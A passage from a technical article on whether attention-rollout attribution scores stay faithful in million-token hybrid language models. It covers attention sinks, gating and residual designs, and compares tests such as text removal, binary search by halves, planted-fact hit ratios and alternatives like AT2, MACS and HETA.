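One of these entries is −0.48 and the row adds up to 0.32, so the entries aren't shares and can't serve as probabilities in a random walk. In the simple version without the correction, even their size is arbitrary, because multiplying all keys by 10 and dividing all values by 10 makes each α ten times larger but leaves every output unchanged. An implicit weight can therefore be interpreted only together with its value vector. Using the length of α(t, s)·f(x_s) removes the arbitrary scale, but it also removes the sign.

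The decay factors limit how far back a linear layer can reach. Rizwan and colleagues initialized theirs between about 0.78 and 0.999. A factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of a contribution after 1,000 tokens and practically nothing after a million. To keep a tenth of a contribution over a million tokens, the factor has to average 0.9999977. Most very long links in a hybrid model therefore probably run through its dense layers. The factors also depend on the text, so a token can clear the state and remove earlier evidence without having a strong link of its own.

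The signed version is cheap to compute. Going backwards from the last token, the program updates one vector G per head and reads off each token's sum:

G ← r(s) · q_s + D_(s+1) · G, and u(s) = k_s · G

This takes one step per token instead of one per pair of tokens, but it gives only sums of signed weights. Taking absolute values or setting negative entries to zero requires computing the weight for every pair separately.

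### A small hybrid

Suppose a model has three tokens, with a linear-attention layer at the bottom and a dense-attention layer at the top. The linear layer's implicit matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0), (−0.48, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1); the second row comes from the example above. In the dense layer, the third token's attention weights are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). With λ = ½, its links in that layer are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. The third token's scores depend on how the program treats the second row of the linear layer's matrix.

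| Treatment of the linear layer's rows | Row of token 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep signs, don't rescale | (−0.48, 0.8) | −0.034 | 0.315 | 0.600 |
| Keep signs, rescale to sum to one | (−1.5, 2.5) | −0.213 | 0.613 | 0.600 |
| Absolute values, rescale | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.116 | 0.284 | 0.600 |
| Set negatives to zero, rescale | (0, 1) | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 |

Only the first treatment matches how this toy network mixes its value vectors. Token 1 contributes 0.05 to the answer directly and −0.084 through token 2, so the two routes partly cancel. Rescaling with signs kept exaggerates both positive and negative scores and puts token 2 ahead of token 3. Taking absolute values more than triples the magnitude of token 1's score. Setting negative weights to zero leaves only token 1's direct route.

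The exact scores add up to 0.88, and one is negative, so they are no longer shares. A negative score also doesn't mean that the token counted against the answer, because later layers can reverse the sign. In a real hybrid, most layers use linear attention. According to SGLang, a software project for running language models, K3 repeats three linear layers and one dense layer 23 times, then ends with another dense layer.

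### Links across depth

K3 also changes the vertical links of the attention graph. With Attention Residuals, the input to each layer is a weighted average of earlier results instead of their running sum:

h = Σ αₙ · bₙ

where b₀ is the token's input vector, each later bₙ is the sum of the outputs of one block of layers, and a softmax computes the αₙ.

Each αₙ becomes a link from a token in a lower row of the graph to the same token several layers up. These links connect no new pairs of tokens, but they let information bypass whole blocks. The model computes the link weights for every token, so they can replace an assumed residual weight. Because the bₙ differ in size, αₙ·‖bₙ‖, rescaled to sum to one, is a better link weight than αₙ alone. A program that works from the top layer down needs one extra vector per block to hold the mass that skips layers.

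The weights may not single out particular blocks very clearly. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that in deep layers the largest weight is only about 0.2 when a model averages over accumulated states, but about 0.6 when it averages over the changes each layer made.

DeepSeek-V4 keeps links between neighbouring layers but carries four vectors per token instead of one and mixes them in each layer. This adds no links between tokens either, but measuring λ requires accounting for all four vectors.

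### Attention sinks in newer designs

Several of these models also let a head do nothing, which removes one reason for attention sinks. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues added a gate that can shrink each head's output towards zero. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the share of attention on the first token in a model with 15 billion parameters fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest values in its token vectors fell from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate score, the first token still received 30.1% of attention.

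This would be a large improvement for rollout. If every token gives the first token the average share of its attention in each of 32 layers, the first token holds 78% of the mass at λ = 0.1 without the gate and 14% with it. At the conventional residual weight, λ = ½, the gate lowers that share from 99.98% to 54%, which is still too high for this weight to be safe.

The link weights also have to account for the gate. The gate acts after softmax, so a head with a closed gate still has attention weights that sum to one, and a plain average over heads counts that head in full. Measuring the norm of each contribution after the gate fixes this.

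DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned number to each head's softmax denominator, so a row of attention weights can add up to, for example, 0.2, with the other 0.8 going to no token. With λ set to ½, the missing part should be assigned to the residual connection, which lowers the effective attention share to 0.1. With a measured λ, one should instead rescale the row to add up to one, because λ already reflects the smaller update. The test that r adds up to one after every layer works only if the program makes one of these two corrections.

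Rizwan and colleagues set out to test whether such designs still work at a million tokens. Their SinkProbe measures attention on the first token, the largest values in the token vectors, and how well a model finds a fact at different positions. They applied it to four models with about 1 million parameters and 8 layers each, training every model three times on inputs of 96 tokens. Each model had to return the value paired with a key hidden among filler. Guessing scores 8.3%, and returning any value in the text scores 25%.

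| Model, at 96 tokens | Facts found | Attention on first token | Largest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 32.0% | 0.32 ± 0.20 | 74.9 |
| Dense with gate | 28.1% | 0.26 ± 0.18 | 36.2 |
| Hybrid, 3 linear layers per dense layer | 6.0% | 0.18 ± 0.10 | 97.9 |
| Hybrid with Attention Residuals | 5.7% | 0.20 ± 0.18 | 38.9 |

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sink strength, large values and position bias move independently. The evidence is good for the first two. The gate halved the largest values and Attention Residuals cut them by 60%, while attention on the first token stayed within the spread between training runs. (Part of the 60% is automatic, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest input.)

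The evidence on position bias is weaker. The hybrids never learned the task, probably because their linear layers lacked the correction that Kimi Delta Attention uses, so only the two dense models can be used to test for it. At 768 tokens, the longest inputs tested, the gated model found 22% of the facts in the first tenth of the text and 50% of those in the last tenth. But when the text was divided into quarters, it found about 36% in both the first and the last, so the results are too sensitive to the grouping to establish much.

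When Rizwan and colleagues trained the dense model to predict only the answer instead of every token, attention on the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, with almost no change in the facts found. A model's design alone therefore doesn't determine whether it has an attention sink. In the small gated model, the gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues, so the small model isn't evidence against gating.

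Despite this preprint's title, its longest measurement covers fewer than 1,000 tokens, far short of a million. Rizwan and colleagues plan to measure K3 at up to a million tokens, but their plan doesn't include rollout. Neither they nor DeepSeek's two reports compare rollout scores with the effect of removing tokens, and Jin and colleagues tested only decoders with dense attention in every layer. These works therefore provide no faithfulness result for rollout on DeepSeek-V4, V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3 at any length.

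## Testing whether the scores reflect what the model used

People who compute rollout on a million tokens usually have no published test of it for their model, so they have to run their own. They can first compare the scores with what position alone would predict, then move a known fact through the prompt, then remove text to see whether the effects match the scores, and finally repeat everything on longer inputs. The first comparison takes the least work, and many sets of scores will probably fail it.

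### Comparing the scores with position

The simplest baseline is closeness to the answer, 1 divided by the distance in tokens. If its rank correlation with the scores is near 1 or −1, the scores reflect little more than the order of the tokens. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a position effect, because scores that depend entirely on position can follow a U-shaped pattern that is uncorrelated with distance.

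An average map shows the U-shape too. This map averages the rollout scores at each position over unrelated texts of the same length, with the same instructions and question around them. If a prompt's own map ranks the positions almost exactly as the average does, it contains very little about that prompt. Otherwise, dividing each score by the average for its position shows which tokens stand out. At a million tokens, each text takes about 17 minutes of attention computation on one GPU (11 for the run and 5 to 6 for the trace), so 20 texts take between five and six hours. With so few texts, averaging over blocks of neighbouring positions also helps.

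One can also remove the content from the graph itself, which doesn't require replacing any words in the prompt. Chowdhury's formula for uniform attention needs only λ and the number of layers, though it leaves out attention sinks. Jin and colleagues ran a similar control on effective resistance, using prompts of about 130 or 260 tokens. They gave every link the same weight, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.99 and 0.98 with the ranking from the measured sensitivities of two Qwen3 models. The measurements had therefore contributed almost nothing to the order of the tokens.

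### Moving a fact through the prompt

Suppose someone places the same fact in each of a document's three parts in turn. These invented rollout scores show a common difficulty.

| Location of the fact | Score of part 1 | Score of part 2 | Score of part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Part 2 | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Part 3 | 69% | 10% | 21% |

Every row has its highest score in part 1, wherever the fact is. Each part still scores 3 or 4 percentage points higher when it contains the fact, so the scores do respond to the fact, but position affects them much more. A single real prompt supplies only one row of this table, so the reader needs the average map to see the response. If each part's score were the same wherever the fact was, no correction would help.

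The model may also rely on the fact more at some depths than at others, in which case the score should change too. It's therefore necessary to check the answer at every depth and measure how much it changes when the fact is removed.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords into one prompt and asked for the password. The models consistently favoured the first. A score biased towards the start of the prompt would look accurate here, but it would rank the first password highest even if the model had used the third. Asking for the last password instead would show whether the score reflects what the model used or only this bias, provided the model complies.

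### Removing text and measuring the effect

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give two measures that work for sentences or paragraphs as well as tokens. They call these units sources. If Y is the response that the model gave to the full input, then

top-k drop = log p(Y | full input) − log p(Y | input without the k highest-scoring sources)

This shows whether the method finds the most important sources, but not whether it ranks the others well. The linear datamodeling score tests the rest of the ranking. Many random sets of sources are removed, and the probability of Y is recorded each time. The prediction for each run is the sum of the remaining sources' scores, and the linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities.

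The result depends on how the text is removed. Deleting it shifts the positions of everything after it. Replacing it with text of the same length avoids this, but the replacement has effects of its own, so it's best to measure the effect of each removal with two different replacements. If the two measurements correlate at r, a standard estimate of the highest correlation any score could have with their average is √(2r/(1 + r)). For Jin and colleagues' replacements, this ceiling is 0.86 to 0.91, which they treat as a rough guide.

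Huang and Chan add a choice between dynamic and fixed routing. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention after the change, while fixed routing keeps the attention weights of the original run, so only the content that travels along the links changes. Rollout assumes fixed attention, so it can't be expected to predict the effects of changes in attention, but most users want to know the dynamic result. Running both versions shows whether a failure comes from the scores or from influence that works by redirecting attention.

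The last thing to do with the measured effects is to separate them from position. Let s be the score, e the effect and p the closeness to the answer. The correlation of s and e with position held constant is

(ρ_se − ρ_sp·ρ_ep) / √((1 − ρ_sp²)(1 − ρ_ep²))

Applying this formula to Jin and colleagues' averages for the Wikipedia questions gives only approximate results, because they are averages. For Llama 3.2 3B, rollout correlated at 0.37 with the effects and −0.76 with closeness, and closeness correlated at −0.10 with the effects. Holding position constant raises rollout's correlation with the effects from 0.37 to 0.45. For Qwen3-1.7B, it changes little, from 0.28 to 0.26. So on prompts of at most 307 tokens, rollout seems to contain some information about content that its position pattern partly hides. Even with this correction, rollout's correlation with the effects is well below that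 of the best-path score.

### Searching by halves

Removing tokens one at a time from a million-token prompt would take about 20 years of attention computation on one GPU. A search by halves takes hours:

1. Replace the first half of the document with unrelated text of the same kind, and record how far the probability of the answer falls.
2. Put the first half back and do the same with the second half.
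3. Keep the half whose loss did more damage, cut it in two and repeat.

The search needs 13 rounds, or 26 runs, to narrow a million tokens to a block of 128. At 11 minutes per run, that takes a little under five hours. When the replaced half comes second, the model can reuse its stored keys and values for the text before it, which saves some of this time.

The procedure works if the answer depends on one place in the input, but it fails if both halves contain the evidence, because the model can still answer when either half is removed. Both drops are then close to zero, and the search continues into whichever half's removal happened to cause more disturbance. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* similarly describes methods that estimate influence from many removals as sensitive to redundancy.

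Testing each half alone reveals the problem. In the table, the question stays in place throughout.

| Evidence in the document | Without first half | Without second half | First half alone | Second half alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, in the first half | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| The same fact in both halves | right | right | right | right |
| Two required facts, one in each half | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

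When the document repeats the evidence, a different search works better. It keeps only the first m tokens of the document, replaces the rest with unrelated text, and looks for the smallest m at which the model still answers correctly. Binary search finds this m to within a block in 13 runs, and it marks the end of the first copy. Overwriting that copy and searching again finds the next one, and the process ends when the model can no longer answer from the whole document. If the answer requires two facts, the first search finds the later one. The search assumes that adding more of the document never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but distracting passages can do so.

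Repeated information in the input also affects how to interpret the correlations. If a contract states a date in two clauses, removing either one alone may not change the model's answer, even if the model uses both. A score that ranks both clauses highly would then look unfaithful. Removing both together is a fairer test, and testing with an invented fact that appears only once avoids the problem.

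A rank correlation needs effects for weak spans as well as strong ones, so finding one passage isn't enough. Testing 50 spans, some with high scores and some chosen at random, with two replacements each takes 100 runs. At a million tokens, that's about 18 hours on one GPU, so it makes sense to do most of this work on shorter inputs.

### Repeating the test on longer inputs

The fact, the question and the fact's relative depth should stay the same at every length, so that only the amount of surrounding text changes. If each input is four times as long as the one before, six inputs cover the range from about 1,000 tokens to a million. Because attention compute grows with the square of the length, the five shorter inputs together add about 7% to the compute needed for the longest.

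At each length, the test should record the rank of the fact among spans of equal size, the correlation of the scores with measured effects, and the same two numbers for the position baselines. Once a baseline does as well as rollout, there is no reason to trust rollout at greater lengths. At the short lengths, full attention matrices fit in memory, so one can also check the one-row program against the ordinary calculation, and the search by halves against single-token replacement.

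### The planted-fact test

Zhang and colleagues have carried out part of this programme. Each of their prompts contains a system prompt with instructions, a long irrelevant text, a secret message and a question about it at the end. The message gives the password to "the zone of Hagazin", an invented place, so the model can't know the answer from training. They place it at depths from 10% to 90% and first confirm that the model answers correctly. Then they rescale each method's scores to sum to one and compute

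hit ratio = (score of system prompt + secret message + question) / total score

Everything else is irrelevant by construction, so an ideal method would have a hit ratio near 1.

They included rollout in a first comparison of seven methods on Llama 2 7B, with 500 to 4,000 tokens of text. They show its results only as a curve in a figure. The tables omit rollout, and the appendix describes how they computed it but lists no values. They write that all seven methods fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens and that several came close to the level of equal scores beyond 2,000, but they don't say whether rollout was among those.

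For the other methods there are numbers up to 10,000 tokens. The table shows a selection of hit ratios for one-token answers, in percent.

| Score | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 | Mistral 7B, 1,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Size of input gradient | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
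| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. AT2 is the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, explained below. ABO, attention bias optimisation, is Zhang and colleagues' own. It adds a number bⱼ to every attention score for token j before softmax, the same in all heads and layers, and adjusts these numbers to minimise

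−log p(answer) + μ · Σ σ(bⱼ)

where μ is a small weight and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term rewards attention to tokens that support the answer, and the second discourages large biases everywhere else. The final biases are the scores.

ABO takes 50 to 200 optimisation steps per answer. One forward and backward pass through the attention of a million-token prompt takes about 38 minutes by the running times estimated earlier, so each answer would need between one and five days on one GPU. Subtracting the same amount from every bias also leaves the attention unchanged but lowers the penalty, so the formula has no definite minimum and the result depends partly on when the optimisation stops. Zhang and colleagues report that scores vary between runs, but attribute this to the shape of the optimisation problem.

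### What the hit ratio leaves out

A method's hit ratio can fall as the input grows even if the method still ranks the relevant tokens first. On Mistral, giving every token the same score produces a hit ratio of 7.2% at 1,000 tokens and 0.72% at 10,000, so 72 tokens count as relevant in both cases. A method that gives each of these 72 tokens ten times the score of every other token ranks them perfectly at any length, but its hit ratio falls from 44% at 1,000 tokens to 7% at 10,000 and 0.07% at a million.

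Irrelevant tokens each receive a small share of the score, but there are so many of them that these shares add up. AT2's 5.6% at 10,000 tokens is therefore compatible with a good ranking, though it doesn't prove one. AT2 improved relative to equal scoring, giving relevant tokens 2.8 times as much as they would get under equal scores at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times as much at 10,000. ABO went from 6 times to 21 times. The accumulated small shares are a problem for someone who wants to know what fraction of the score is meaningful, but mostly not for someone looking for the top five passages.

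The ratio can also be high for the wrong reason, since the system prompt and the question count as hits. A score based only on closeness to the answer would give the last token 1, the one before it ½, then ⅓ and so on. The question in Zhang and colleagues' example has 19 tokens. If the question ends the prompt, it gets 47% of the total score at 1,000 tokens and 36% at 10,000. This beats ABO at every length in the table, even though the score doesn't identify the password. A rollout that had fully collapsed onto the first token would have a ratio near 1, because that token belongs to the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues' rollout curve fell with length instead, perhaps because they left out the marker at the start of the text, but their description doesn't make this clear.

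Counting only the secret message as a hit removes both loopholes, and measuring its rank instead of its share also removes the dependence on length. AUROC is a suitable measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant token outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so random scores give 0.5. On Jin and colleagues' synthetic prompts of at most 298 tokens, rollout had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.73, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for the best-path score.

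Zhang and colleagues' pruning test also depends on rank. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from questions that require combining Wikipedia passages, then had the model answer from the rest. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 81.7% under ABO and 81.2% under AT2. With 95% removed, it was 51.2% under ABO and 36.2% under AT2. ABO scored higher in both cases, but until most of the text is removed, its lead is much smaller than the hit ratios suggest. This test also has no results for rollout.

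### Attention-based alternatives and their tests

AT2 starts from the observation that only some attention heads are useful for tracing answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give every head a coefficient θ and score a source by

Σ θ · (attention from the response to the source), summed over all heads in all layers

AT2 uses one coefficient per attention head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024. It fits them once, by removing random sources from a set of training examples and predicting the changes in the response. After that, a new prompt needs no removals. "Learning to Attribute with Attention" reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that perform many removals for each example, including in cases where a plain average of the attention weights is quite inaccurate. The formula doesn't trace paths through the layers, so its success is further evidence that much of the usable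 signal is in the direct attention from the answer, as Jin and colleagues found for copied words. The fitting can also handle sinks without a separate rule, because a head that mostly attends to a sink can receive a coefficient near zero. It is still unknown whether coefficients fitted on short examples suit inputs of a million tokens.

MACS, proposed by Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also uses only attention from the position that produces the output. For each input token, it takes the largest attention weight over all heads in a layer, mixes in a floor and multiplies the results across layers:

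score = Π (0.8 · largest weight + 0.2)

The floor keeps a token's score from dropping to zero just because one layer gave it no attention. Lan and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions about passages that averaged 169 tokens and never exceeded 512. The first column of the table shows how well each score ranks the answer words above the rest of the passage, where 1 is perfect. It counts only the step of each response at which the method did best. The second column compares the effect of hiding the lowest-scoring tokens with that of hiding the highest-scoring ones, up to 20% of the passage. A larger value means the high-scoring tokens mattered more to the response.

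| Score | Ranking of answer words | Effect of hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was barely better than random at ranking the answer words. It did somewhat better in the second column, where it beat AtMan. The ranking included only tokens from the passage, so no method could rank the sink at the start of the prompt first. On a complete prompt, MACS would probably rank that sink very high, because the sink receives strong attention in nearly every layer.

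Lan and colleagues also measured memory use on 70 news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens. On an 80 GB GPU, rollout used 2.7 times as much memory as the model alone for the articles it could finish, and ran out of memory on longer ones. This limit applies to programs that keep whole matrices, and the one-row calculation avoids it. MACS needs only one row per head, which takes about 2 GB for a million tokens and 1,024 heads.

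HETA uses rollout as one of its ingredients. Its score for a token is

rollout with value-vector lengths × (½ · curvature + ½ · information lost when the token is masked)

so a token with a rollout score near zero gets a HETA score near zero, whatever the other two measurements show. If rollout collapses on a long input, HETA inherits the collapse.

The HETA paper compares its score with plain rollout on 2,000 short texts. Each text consists of a story passage, then a science passage containing the answer, then the question. The measure is the score on the annotated evidence in the science passage minus the score on the story. Rollout came out between −0.52 and −0.39 on four models, the lowest of ten methods on each, at a standard length of 512 tokens. Because the story always comes first, the test penalises any bias towards the start, and a method could do well just by favouring later text.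 The result is convincing evidence that rollout favours early text, but it is less informative about how rollout would do if the order varied. HETA's own values, 4.25 to 5.10, can't be right on the stated definition, which only allows values between −1 and 1.

The paper's other comparisons use two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. These are the uncorrected forms of the two blanking tests that Huang and Chan use, so a method can win just because its scores are higher on average. For example, if each score is the probability of keeping a token, scores of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) keep half the tokens on average, while their squares keep only about a third, even though both rank the tokens the same way.

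Rollout is an extreme case. Its scores sum to one, so using them unchanged as probabilities would keep an average of one token, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the input:

(1/n) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

The tokens stay in the same order. The experiments repeat the test for values of π between 0 and 1, which shows whether a method needs a lot of text or a little to preserve the answer. They don't include rollout, but this correction is essential for testing it on a long input.

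### Why two findings about rollout seem to conflict

Herasimchyk and colleagues found that rollout closely matches measured influence, whereas Jin and colleagues found that it mostly encodes position. Part of the disagreement comes from the residual weight, λ. Herasimchyk and colleagues got the close match with a measured λ. Jin and colleagues used the conventional ½, which also did badly in Herasimchyk and colleagues' comparison.

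The rest comes from what each experiment compares. Write the influence of position i in prompt x as

u(x, i) = m(i) + d(x, i)

where m(i) is the average over many texts and d(x, i) is what this prompt adds or takes away. Herasimchyk and colleagues average first, so d disappears and they test m. They say themselves that their target is systematic position bias and not attribution for a specific input. Jin and colleagues rank tokens within one prompt, where d can decide the order. A score equal to m(i), which matches the average perfectly, can do badly there. If m and d are unrelated, its ordinary correlation with u is the square root of the share of the variance that m accounts for. With a share of 5%, that is 0.22.

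The first test depends little on individual prompts. Herasimchyk and colleagues average λ and the attention links separately in each layer and then compute a single rollout, rather than averaging the rollouts of all texts. This discards every connection between what happens in different layers for the same text, yet it changes the profile by at most 0.0065. On the same distance scale, the mismatch with measured influence averages 0.09. Because removing this information has no noticeable effect on the result, the test can't show whether the information was correct.

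The two findings can therefore both be true, even of the same model, and both are consistent with a U-shaped influence profile. Jin and colleagues report almost no correlation between distance and the effect of replacing a word, but a U-shape could also produce that result, and they scored only 12 tokens per prompt, many chosen because they were relevant. Neither experiment tests how well rollout with a measured λ ranks tokens within a single prompt. Such a test would show whether the better residual weight helps with attribution or only corrects the average.

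None of these experiments comes close to a million tokens. Lan and colleagues' ranking results for rollout stop at 512 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues' average profiles stop at 2,048. Zhang and colleagues scored rollout on the longest input, 4,000 tokens, in their planted-fact test, but they plotted that result as a point on a curve without printing its value.
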